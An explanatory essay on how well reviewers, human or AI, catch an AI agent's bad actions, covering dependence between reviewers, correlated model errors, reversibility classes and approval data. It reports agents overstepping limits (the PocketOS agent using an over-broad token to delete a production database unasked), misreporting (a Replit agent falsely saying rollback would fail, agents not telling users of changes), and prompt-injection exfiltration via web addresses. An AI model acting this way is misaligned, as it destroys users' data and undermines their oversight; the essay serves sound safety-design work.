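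Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the others to follow. As far as anyone knows, agents have no conscience to clear as Hoffmann's jurors did, so their similar behaviour may have a different cause. But the similarity suggests that having a second AI agent review the first won't automatically avoid the problem.

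Research on juries makes the failure of mutual critique less surprising. Blume describes an experiment by Mona Lynch and Craig Haney in which mock jurors discussed their sentencing instructions as a group. They understood the instructions no better afterwards, while support for death rose from 54% to 66%. In a discussion, people hear what the others think before they have settled their own view. One of the Indiana jurors in Hoffmann's interviews had wanted a death sentence but gave way to the majority for life, partly because he felt the others might know more than he did.

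### When a second check helps

A second check is most likely to help when the second reviewer records her own answer before seeing the first one. This takes more work, because she has to redo the review. The evidence for independent checks is also partly indirect. The hospital study shows that a check adds little when the reviewer has already seen the first answer, but it doesn't show that an independent check adds a lot. Independence also doesn't remove social loafing, since Cymek's volunteers put in less effort merely because they believed they had a partner.

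Each reviewer therefore also needs a reason to act as though no one else will catch the mistake. Hoffmann proposed that judges tell every capital jury, in strong and plain language, that each member is responsible. He admitted that no research yet showed the best way to make jurors feel responsible. The results with AI teams give his idea some support, although a safety lead has a specific job, which probably has more effect than a general reminder that everyone is responsible.

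A reviewer with doubts should also be able to pass a case on without approving it. Marshall's point about one-way appeals applies to any system in which only approvals go forward. If refusing an AI agent's request ends the matter and approving it sends it to a manager, a junior employee may approve a request that worries her just so the manager will see it. The manager then takes her approval as reassurance. Letting her send the request up undecided, with the reason for her doubt, would prevent this.

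Suppose the tennis club requires both the treasurer and the secretary to approve the deletion of last year's payment records. If the secretary sees that the treasurer has approved it, she will probably approve it too. It would be better to ask her a question the treasurer hasn't answered, such as whether the club has a working backup, and to have her open the backup before she replies.

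## How much protection each extra reviewer adds

If reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that they all miss the same error is the product of their miss rates:

P(all miss) = miss rate of reviewer 1 × miss rate of reviewer 2 × …

If each reviewer independently misses 20% of wrong actions, two reviewers let through 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and three let through 0.8%. Of 100 wrong actions, the first reviewer stops 80, the second stops 16 and the third stops about three, so each extra reviewer adds much less protection than the one before.

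By this formula, ten mediocre reviewers would let through about one wrong action in ten million. That isn't believable, because the formula assumes that an error one reviewer missed is no harder for the next to catch than any other error. It usually is harder, since some errors are well hidden and reviewers often look at the same evidence.

### The nuclear industry's formulas

Nuclear engineers needed numbers for this problem because power plant workers routinely check each other. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) gives an example of how badly the independence assumption can fail. An operator has a 1% chance of forgetting to reopen a valve after maintenance, and the system works if either of two valves is open. Because the valves are next to each other, an operator who forgets one will forget both, so the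 chance of failure is one in 100. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would give one in 10,000.

The handbook sets out five levels of dependence, and its final edition (1983) kept the same formulas. In the table, N is the second reviewer's miss rate when working alone, and the last two columns assume both reviewers have a miss rate of 20%.

| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | With N = 0.2 | Both miss |
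|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula:

miss rate after a first miss = a + (1 − a) × N

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. In effect, the second reviewer copies the first one's miss with probability a and otherwise reviews the action normally. When the two reviewers have the same miss rate, a also equals the correlation between their misses.

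The formula implies that a second reviewer's skill matters less than one would expect. Under high dependence, a reviewer who misses only 1% of errors when working alone still misses 50.5% of the errors that got past her colleague, and no amount of training would let her catch more than half of them.

### Where the levels came from

Swain and Guttmann chose these levels by judgment rather than measurement. They tried several ways of dividing up the range and kept the one whose results seemed believable. A logarithmic scale made double failures look too rare. With evenly spaced levels, even low dependence raised the failure rate too much. They called their chosen values "interim values" and hoped others would check them.

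More than forty years later, analysts still use the same values. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate dependence from data, using students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of steps, the degree of dependence was between 20% and 100%, well above the handbook's low level.

This is weak evidence about reviewers, though. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 students and only one or two double failures, and the same student performed both steps. Yang and Park also assumed that students would fail only 0.1% of steps if the steps were independent, although students failed some steps far more often. If the true figure were 10%, the lowest estimate would drop from 20% to about 11%. The formulas are therefore better for comparing arrangements than for predicting how a particular pair of reviewers will perform.

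They probably also understate how much long chains of reviewers let through, because the handbook assumes that each step depends only on the one before it. Swain and Guttmann admit this is a simplification. Under high dependence, it means that three reviewers let through 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.2%, and the figure keeps falling with each added reviewer.

Suppose that 10% of wrong actions look fine on the evidence the reviewers have, and that each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the others. Each reviewer then misses 20% of wrong actions overall. Two reviewers let through 11.1%, three let through 10.1%, and a hundred still let through 10%. Appeal judges are in this situation when the police have hidden a file.

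### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Swain and Guttmann thought it "most unusual" for a checker to be fully independent of the person whose work they check. In their guidelines, dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time or space, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities.

They illustrate the levels of dependence with a man preparing his own tax return. If he checks a column of figures by immediately adding it again in the same direction, he will probably repeat any mistake (high dependence). Adding from the bottom up is better, but a badly written 3 that looks like an 8 could still fool him twice. If he waits a day and starts again without looking at his earlier work, the new arithmetic is practically independent, though he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction on the form the same way. If he gives an accountant a false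 but plausible list of expenses, the accountant will depend on it completely.

In 2021, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a newer model of how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. Similarly, suppose the tennis club's treasurer approves a reminder to a member who has already paid, and the agent then marks that member as owing money. If the secretary checks the reminder against the membership list, it will look correct. She would have to check the bank statement instead to catch the mistake.

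Reviewers can reduce dependence by using different sources, working at different times and recording an answer before they see anyone else's. This can help more than adding another reviewer. In the handbook's model, cutting the dependence between two reviewers from high to low reduces the errors they let through from 12% to 4.8%. Adding a third highly dependent reviewer instead reduces them only to 7.2% and takes another person's time.

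Herberger and Boring (2016) point out in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that dependence can even be negative. A reviewer may be especially good at catching what a colleague misses. If half of all errors are wrong amounts and half are wrong recipients, the treasurer could check every amount and the secretary every recipient. Each would miss half the errors, but together they could catch them all. Two independent reviewers with the same miss rates would let a quarter through. The drawback is that only one person would check for each kind of error.

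### When each reviewer relaxes

So far, the second reviewer has had no effect on how hard the first one works. Suppose instead that both take less care because they know about each other. If each now misses a share r of errors, independently, the pair does no better than one careful reviewer when:

r × r = 0.2, so r = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

Two independent reviewers who relax until they each miss about 45% of errors therefore give no more protection than one who misses 20%. Under high dependence, the pair loses its advantage sooner, once each reviewer misses about 31%.

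Both effects could be present in the control-room experiment, where people with a partner found roughly a quarter fewer failures than people working alone. If a careful reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors, a drop of a quarter leaves 60%. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% would let through 16% of errors, slightly better than the 20% that one careful reviewer would. With moderate dependence they would let through 19.4%, which is almost no improvement, and the pairs in the experiment did no better than one person.

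### Who can stop an action, and at what cost

When every reviewer can veto an action, each reviewer also stops some good actions. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the wrong ones and stops 5% of the good ones. How many wrong actions get through, and how many good ones get stopped, depends heavily on the voting rule.

| Rule | Wrong actions let through (of 20) | Good actions stopped (of 980) |
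|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4 | 49 |
| Two reviewers, either may stop it | 0.8 | 96 |
| Three reviewers, any may stop it | 0.2 | 140 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to stop it | 7.2 | 2 |
| Three reviewers, two must agree to stop it | 2.1 | 7 |

If any one reviewer can stop an action, adding a second reviewer blocks about 15 good actions for every additional wrong one. Adding a third reviewer blocks about 69. That may be acceptable if a wrong action would delete the only copy of something, but it would be far too many for routine emails.

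Dependence between reviewers doesn't necessarily improve this trade-off. If their wrong stops overlap as much as their misses do, high dependence halves both the extra errors caught and the extra good actions stopped. The ratio between the two is still 15 to one, and the second reviewer takes just as long.

Reviewing one after another also delays good actions the most, because they have to wait for every reviewer in turn. If the reviewers work at the same time, an action waits only for the slowest of them, and no earlier verdict can influence anyone. The other reviewers then also have to review the actions that the first would have stopped, but here those are only 65 of the 1,000.

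Death penalty appeals mostly let any reviewer stop the action, since one court's reversal is enough unless a higher court overturns it. By contrast, North Carolina's three-judge innocence panel can clear someone only if all three judges agree. If each judge independently recognised 80% of innocent people, the panel would clear only 51% of them (0.8³).

Under this rule, dependence helps. Swain and Guttmann point out that dependence raises the chance of failure when one success is enough, and lowers it when every person has to succeed. With high dependence, the three judges would clear about 65% of innocent people. Requiring agreement makes sense when the intervention is hard to undo, but when an AI agent's action is irreversible, it guards against wrongly blocking the action instead of wrongly allowing it. A refusal can usually be reconsidered, so one serious objection should be enough to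 delay the action.

### When more guards make a site less safe

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the danger. Sagan gave three reasons:

- Common-mode error: one failure can defeat several protections at once. More guards also mean a greater chance that one of them is working with the terrorists. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being a traitor (an invented figure), a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of including one, and a force of 100 has nearly 10%.
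- Social shirking: guards may do less because they expect the others to do the work.
- Overcompensation: people may take bigger risks because they feel better protected.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found that common-mode errors could make additional guards counterproductive and that shirking made the problem worse. The simulation can show only that Sagan's argument is coherent, because its results depend on the rules its designer chose.

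In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn agreed that a larger guard force is more likely to include a traitor, but replied that it can also cope with one better. A larger force can keep two guards together at every critical point so that a traitor is never alone there, while a small force may not have enough people to do this.

The insider risk from a reviewer depends on what the reviewer can do. A reviewer who can only refuse actions can't let through anything a colleague would have stopped, as long as the colleague stays just as careful. But reviewing sometimes requires access. If the action is sending a confidential file, everyone who checks the file could also leak it.

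Overcompensation may be the bigger risk with AI agents, even though the simulation provided no support for it. A company could let an agent delete its databases because two people must approve each request. If the second approval cuts missed errors from 20% to 12% but the company then lets the agent attempt twice as many dangerous deletions, 24 wrong deletions will get through for every 20 that did before.

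### Different AI models, similar mistakes

Companies often have an AI model screen an agent's actions before a person sees them. Several models would be cheaper than several people, but models' mistakes are far from independent. A panel of models may therefore not get the full benefit shown in the table above, where a majority vote of three independent reviewers beats a single reviewer on both counts.

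*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models even after accounting for shared developers. An approval gate needs a measure of how often two models are both wrong, which the 60% figure doesn't provide. When the only choices are "allow" and "stop", two models that are both wrong always agree.

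Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, supplies one. Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. To summarise the overlap, Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes a panel is worth:

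effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 models and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent votes on a separate task of choosing the better of two answers.

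Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across a wider set of leading models, errors overlapped about as much between models from different companies as between models from the same company. The correlation fell to 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download).

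These correlations fit into the same kind of calculation as before, with a version that allows different miss rates m₁ and m₂:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + correlation × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the models made the same errors when screening an agent's actions. Two leading models that each miss 8% of bad actions would together miss 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Replacing one with a small model that misses 34% would lower that to about 3.6%. So a much weaker reviewer can add more protection than a second strong one, if it fails on different cases. But a small model that is wrong 34% of the time would also stop about a third of the good actions, which few users would tolerate.

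Using a different type of model doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and specialised decision models grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

Majority votes can also overrule a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The votes alone don't show which model is right, but a disagreement can be a reason to ask a person.

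People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli calculated that human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested older models on forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This makes a person a promising second reviewer after a model has screened an action. But these figures compare models with other models and people with other people, so they don't measure how often a person would miss what a model has missed.

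## Sorting an AI agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Each extra reviewer takes time and usually adds less protection than the one before, so it makes sense to save the closest review for actions that nobody can undo. Those actions aren't always easy to identify. In April 2026 a small company lost its main database to a command, although the same action would have been reversible if a person had done it by clicking a button.

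### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database while working on a test version of the system, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this also deleted the backups stored with the database.

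Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole account, far more than the task needed. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it decided that a deletion would help fix an unrelated problem.

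Customers who deleted stored data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent instead sent its request directly from a program, and Railway deleted the data immediately, with no option to undo. The backups also vanished from the customer's screen. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

The data still existed because Railway keeps extra backups at another location in case of disaster, whether or not a customer asks for them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to requests from programs.

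### What decides whether an action is reversible

Crane couldn't reverse the deletion, but Railway's engineers could. Whether an action can be undone depends on who is trying, how much effort or money it takes, how long they have, and whether outsiders have already seen the change or acted on it.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the data engineering teacher alexeyondata, describes a similar case. In February 2026 the teacher let an agent clean up duplicate resources on Amazon's cloud service. The agent instead destroyed the live system, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a backup that the teacher couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. To get a quick answer, the teacher had to upgrade to a support plan that added about 10% to the monthly bill.

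The agent itself may not know whether an action can be undone. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a user's database and then told him a rollback wouldn't work, Fortune (2025) reported. He then recovered the data himself.

Reversibility is also different from severity. An email that can't be unsent may do little harm, while a reversible action may do a lot before anyone reverses it. PocketOS got its data back, but only after car rental firms had spent more than a day without the system they run on.

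Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, mention two earlier lines of research on simpler agents that learn by trial and error. In 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues had agents learn how to reset their surroundings, which helped them avoid situations they couldn't reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues later penalised agents for side effects that made other states unreachable. For example, an agent that broke a vase would lose points because it couldn't restore the vase.

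Research on automated planning defines an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state (*POLAR*, 2026). This definition works in a simulated world with one agent, but it doesn't account for a customer who lacks permission to take those actions, or a colleague who has changed something in the meantime.

### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes according to what recovery would take.

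| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Reading the membership list |
| R1, restorable | The user can put back exactly what was there before | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Booking a tennis court that the club can cancel for a fixed fee |
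| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to the club's bank account |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take back the effect or make up for it | Sending a member's bank details to a stranger |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements. There must be a full record of the earlier state, such as a copy saved beforehand. The person or agent taking the action must already be able to restore that state without help. The change must not have been seen, received or acted on by any outsider. A log of everything the agent did may meet only the first requirement.

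The PocketOS deletion failed the second requirement because only Railway could restore the data, so in hindsight it was R3. Beforehand, R4 would have been the sensible label, since Crane could not have known that a copy would survive.

An action with several effects is classified by the worst one. If the system doesn't recognise a tool and has no trusted information about it, the tool goes into R4 until somebody gives a reason to lower it. This default is inconvenient, but it makes mistakes easier to catch. If a harmless tool is wrongly labelled R4, people soon complain about the approval requests, whereas a dangerous tool wrongly labelled R1 may go unnoticed until it has done damage.

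Whether an action can be undone depends on the details of the request as well as the tool. The same database tool may both look up a record and erase it, so Waghmare and Sufi write rules for particular forms of a request. These rules must describe the safe form exactly, because the absence of an alarming word is weak evidence that a request is safe. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data.

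An operator can lower some actions to R1 by saving the earlier state first. The system has to confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts, and if the copying fails, the action keeps its original class. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure, because the recipients will still know the information after the earlier state is restored.

### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers. All the servers follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. With help from AI, they put 333 tools (62%) in R0, 115 (21%) in R4 and only 88 in the three classes between. (These are shares of tools, which are a poor guide to how often agents take irreversible actions.)

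Toolmakers can attach their own hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into the five classes, and the results differed from their own labels for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The hints were stricter in 85 cases and looser in 33. Some differences were unavoidable because the hints cannot express R2. More worryingly, ten tools that the researchers considered irreversible had a read-only hint.

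The existing labels may be wrong too. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, rated 148 of them and matched the existing label on only 75. The check wasn't independent, because for 139 of the ratings Sufi approved an AI system's proposals in batches, a little like the Texas judges who signed the prosecutors' findings. In at least one proposal, the AI system wrongly rated a browser search tool R0, missing an option that saves the results to a file.

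The disagreements were mostly in the middle of the scale. Sufi agreed with the labels for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4 (85%), but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in R1, R2 and R3 (21%). Of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi left one in R1 and moved the other 30 to a stricter class. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates how often the labels disagree overall. Weighting each class by its true size would raise agreement from 51% to about 74%.

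Reading and publishing seem fairly easy to recognise, but it seems much harder to tell whether someone can restore exactly what was there before. That is a problem because an R1 label would allow an agent to change something without asking first.

Some actions, such as closing a browser tab, are hard to classify because they are neither always reversible nor always irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to recover the text by reopening it. Text from a plain box returned in full in Chromium and Firefox but was lost in Safari. Text from a richer editor, with formatting, was lost in all three. When the page saved every keystroke on the computer, the full draft survived in every browser. "Close tab" therefore has no single class, although the differences between browsers may partly reflect the different ways the researchers ran them.

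This is a reason not to fix the classes permanently. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions similarly, and treats each action's class as a property of the task's tools, known before the agent starts. The tab experiment suggests that a label also needs to include its conditions, such as "R1 if the page saves drafts".

### Posts, emails and notifications

Suppose the tennis club's agent publishes the list of unpaid fees on the club's public page, and the treasurer deletes it ten minutes later. Deleting the list restores the page, but anyone who read it still knows who owes money and may have copied it. The deletion is worthwhile because it limits further damage, but the action was R4 from the moment the agent published the list.

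Somebody has to choose the class when the agent asks for permission, and the club can't prove at that point that nobody will look. It usually can't prove afterward that nobody did. If it could, the deletion would restore everything, and one might object that this classification is too strict.

How to classify sending an email is more disputed. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe a public office where an agent reads incoming mail and forwards each item to the responsible department. They count this forwarding as reversible because the recipients can correct a mistake.

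The office's and the tennis club's labels can both be right. If a letter reaches the wrong clerk in the office, the clerk passes it to a colleague, and it stays inside the organisation. When the tennis club sends a reminder to a member who has already paid, the mistake reaches the person it wrongs. The same "send email" tool therefore needs a different class depending on the address. Even within the office, the label would be too low for a letter containing medical details that only one department may see.

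Notifications also make actions harder to classify. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar is easy to reverse, but it may automatically email twenty people. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental messages and classify the action by whether someone can move the meeting back, though they admit that a reviewer who counts the messages would choose a higher class. Their rule is convenient because almost every action in shared software would otherwise be R4, but it fails when people act on the message, for instance by cancelling a train ticket.

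### Restoring a file and losing a colleague's work

Suppose an agent makes a bad edit to a shared file on Monday and a colleague adds a good paragraph on Tuesday. If somebody restores Sunday's backup on Wednesday, they remove the colleague's paragraph along with the bad edit.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing the edit on four versions of a small file. All four versions gave the same results.

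| What the colleague did later | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit |
| Edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Undoes only the agent's edit |
| Edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

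Merging did best, but a person still has to resolve the cases where it stops. The researchers also made the edits one after another, so they didn't test what happens if a colleague is typing during the restoration.

Undoing an agent's action in a database can also delete someone else's work. In another test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action deleted the table, including that row. The database was then back in its original state, so a check against that state would have reported a perfect recovery.

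*EvoUndo* (2026) tested this on a larger scale, with agents that modify the software they run on. The task was to undo one change while keeping a later, legitimate one. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 times because it wiped out the later change. Snapshots of only the parts the first change had affected did much better, as long as those parts were identified exactly.

An action's class is therefore valid only for a while. An edit that is R1 on Monday can be R3 by Wednesday if a person then has to separate the good changes from the bad.

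### Small steps that are irreversible together

An agent can leak information through steps that each look like R0 because they only read something. Suppose it reads the club's bank statement and then opens a web page. A web address can contain text, and the website's owner can see every address visitors request. If somebody has planted instructions in a message the agent reads, the agent could put the account number into the address and give it away.

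Session tracking is meant to catch such combinations by recording what the agent has done since the session began. In Waghmare and Sufi's version, once the agent has read any data, an action that could send data out counts as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

They tested this "session guard" on 2,158 recorded runs by one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from two benchmarks, one of which plants malicious instructions for the agent to find. The attackers succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. They then counted how often different rules would have required a person's approval.

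| Rule for asking | Harmful actions caught (of 29) | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, but web reading counts as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard catches 11 more harmful actions than the simple rule about writing, with nine more requests. The last row shows that all 11 depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

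The extra requests for human review were also unevenly spread. In the 1,112 harmless runs where the agent handled airline, shopping or telecom customers, the two rules produced the same number of requests. In the 21 harmless runs that used the workplace chat program Slack, requests rose 38%, from 34 to 47. All 11 extra catches came from attacks in the Slack setting. An office where agents move between private messages and the web should therefore expect more protection and noticeably more interruptions.

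Contrary to Waghmare and Sufi's hopes, their classes did not reduce the number of approval requests in harmless runs. More than one in five of the agent's actions in those runs would still have needed approval. The test also can't show how many attacks the guard would prevent, because nobody knows how a person would have answered the requests.

The guard checks for only one kind of sequence. Suppose the club keeps last year's payment records on the treasurer's laptop, in a shared folder and on a memory stick. Deleting the first or second copy is reversible because at least one other remains, but deleting the third is permanent. A system that classified all three deletions at the start would have labelled each one reversible.

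Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a more general remedy for military agents, an irreversibility budget. Each action a gets a score ι(a) from 0 to 1. Looking something up in a database scores 0, and transmitting permission to fire a weapon scores 1. The system adds up the scores as the agent works:

total so far = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total reaches a limit the commander has set, the agent must stop and ask a person for permission to continue. It must also show the commander in advance which actions it plans to take and what total they would reach.

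Groups of agents also share a budget. In Sahoo's hypothetical example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each, or 40 in total, but the group must stop at 25. This prevents many agents from doing a lot of permanent damage together while each stays within its own limit.

A budget suits damage that builds up gradually. A hundred small commitments scoring 0.05 each would use up a budget of 5, although none of them would have worried anybody on its own. A budget is much worse at handling one big action. An agent with a budget of 5 could take five completely irreversible actions, scoring 1 each, before it had to pause, so those actions would still need a separate approval gate.

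Simple addition would also miss the loss of all three copies of the payment records. If each deletion scored 0.1 because other copies existed, the total would be only 0.3 when the last copy was deleted. To avoid this, the system would have to rescore each action just before the agent takes it. Sahoo hasn't tested the budget on real agents and acknowledges that the measures need calibration. The scores also count how many people an action affects, so they mix severity with reversibility, and a commander who sees a total of 3 can't tell which of the two it reflects.

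### Making more actions reversible

A designer can also change an action so that it can be undone. There are several ways to do this, and they fail in different ways. If deleted files stay recoverable for a month, for example, fewer deletions need close review.

A snapshot saves the state of a system before the agent acts. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of an agent's files and running programs. Snapshots can't cover an outside service, such as a booking site, so the system records a compensating action that would undo each change made there. This adds only about 3% overhead. The idea of pairing each step with a compensating one comes from database research in the 1980s.

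Compensating actions don't always restore everything. Waghmare and Sufi tested the recommended way to undo a commit (a saved version) in Git, the program that most software developers use to track changes. It worked in ordinary cases. During a merge, when the developer was combining two lines of work, it restored the files but lost Git's record of the unfinished merge.

Restoring an agent's long-term memory to an earlier version can create new mistakes. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets a user do this with a request in ordinary language, but it doesn't undo what the agent did on other companies' systems. An agent that no longer remembers making a payment might make it again. Keeping a separate list of irreversible actions that the restoration doesn't change would help prevent this.

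Backups can also disappear along with the original, as they seemed to at PocketOS, or turn out not to work. In October 2026 the makers of a Swedish television show lost a finished season and had to edit it again from the raw footage because a backup system had failed. An AI agent reportedly deleted the season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, though the broadcaster blamed human error. After losing the course database, alexeyondata set up a nightly program that builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data, which is a much better test than looking at a list of backups.

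Drafts keep a change provisional until somebody confirms it. For instance, the agent prepares the club's tax return and the treasurer submits it. Safin and Balta call this write staging and note that it requires a system that can hold a proposed change separately from the official record. If the system can't do this, designers can build a holding area outside it, which makes the work slower. A draft only postpones the irreversible step, so the protection depends on how carefully the treasurer reads the return before submitting it.

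Delayed sending holds a message for a few minutes or hours, during which the sender can cancel it. It suits a fee reminder better than an urgent message, such as a warning about a burst pipe. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each time online services carry out a request, they report any terms for undoing it, including the deadline. When one action triggers several others, the earliest deadline would apply to all of them. If an agent books a flight that the user can cancel within 24 hours and a hotel that the user can cancel within two, the whole trip is reversible for two hours. Some services might undo an action without returning the payment, which makes the action compensable at best.

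Soft deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour window, hides data for a set period before erasing it. It works only when data is deleted through a route that supports it, and the PocketOS agent used one that didn't. It also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time, and agents don't reliably help with that. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on tasks such as a cancellation where a second item also matched the request. In one set-up with a reversible action, 12 agents went ahead, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of the runs where they did so.

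In another set-up, four of 13 agents went ahead more often when the action was reversible than when it was irreversible, by 21 to 44 percentage points. That would be reasonable if somebody were going to check the result, but a user who never hears about a mistake will miss the deadline for undoing it. It would be safer for the program that runs the agent to notify the user automatically, listing what changed and how long the user has to undo it.

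## How well people review what AI agents do

Few agent actions appear to be irreversible. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made in late 2025 and early 2026. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person who had to approve only the irreversible actions would get one request for every 125 actions.

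The share of tasks that include an irreversible action is probably much higher than the 0.8% rate for individual tool calls. If a task takes 50 calls, that rate gives an average of four irreversible actions for every ten tasks. Claude also classified each call separately, so it would have missed steps that are irreversible only in combination. It couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, and it had no data on agents built on other companies' models.

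### How supervision changes with experience

About 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Anthropic treats both figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are harder to spot.

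Anthropic could follow individual users only in Claude Code. New users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 past sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Users most often interrupted to correct it or supply missing technical information.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The interviews with 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) fit that conclusion. These developers also set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent and review the result. But users who approve nothing in advance have more steps left to interrupt, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

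Interrupting an agent works when damage builds up slowly or somebody can repair it. It would have done little to help PocketOS, whose database an agent deleted in nine seconds.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users click without reading. It calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, meaning that people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

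The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests may deserve approval. If only 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

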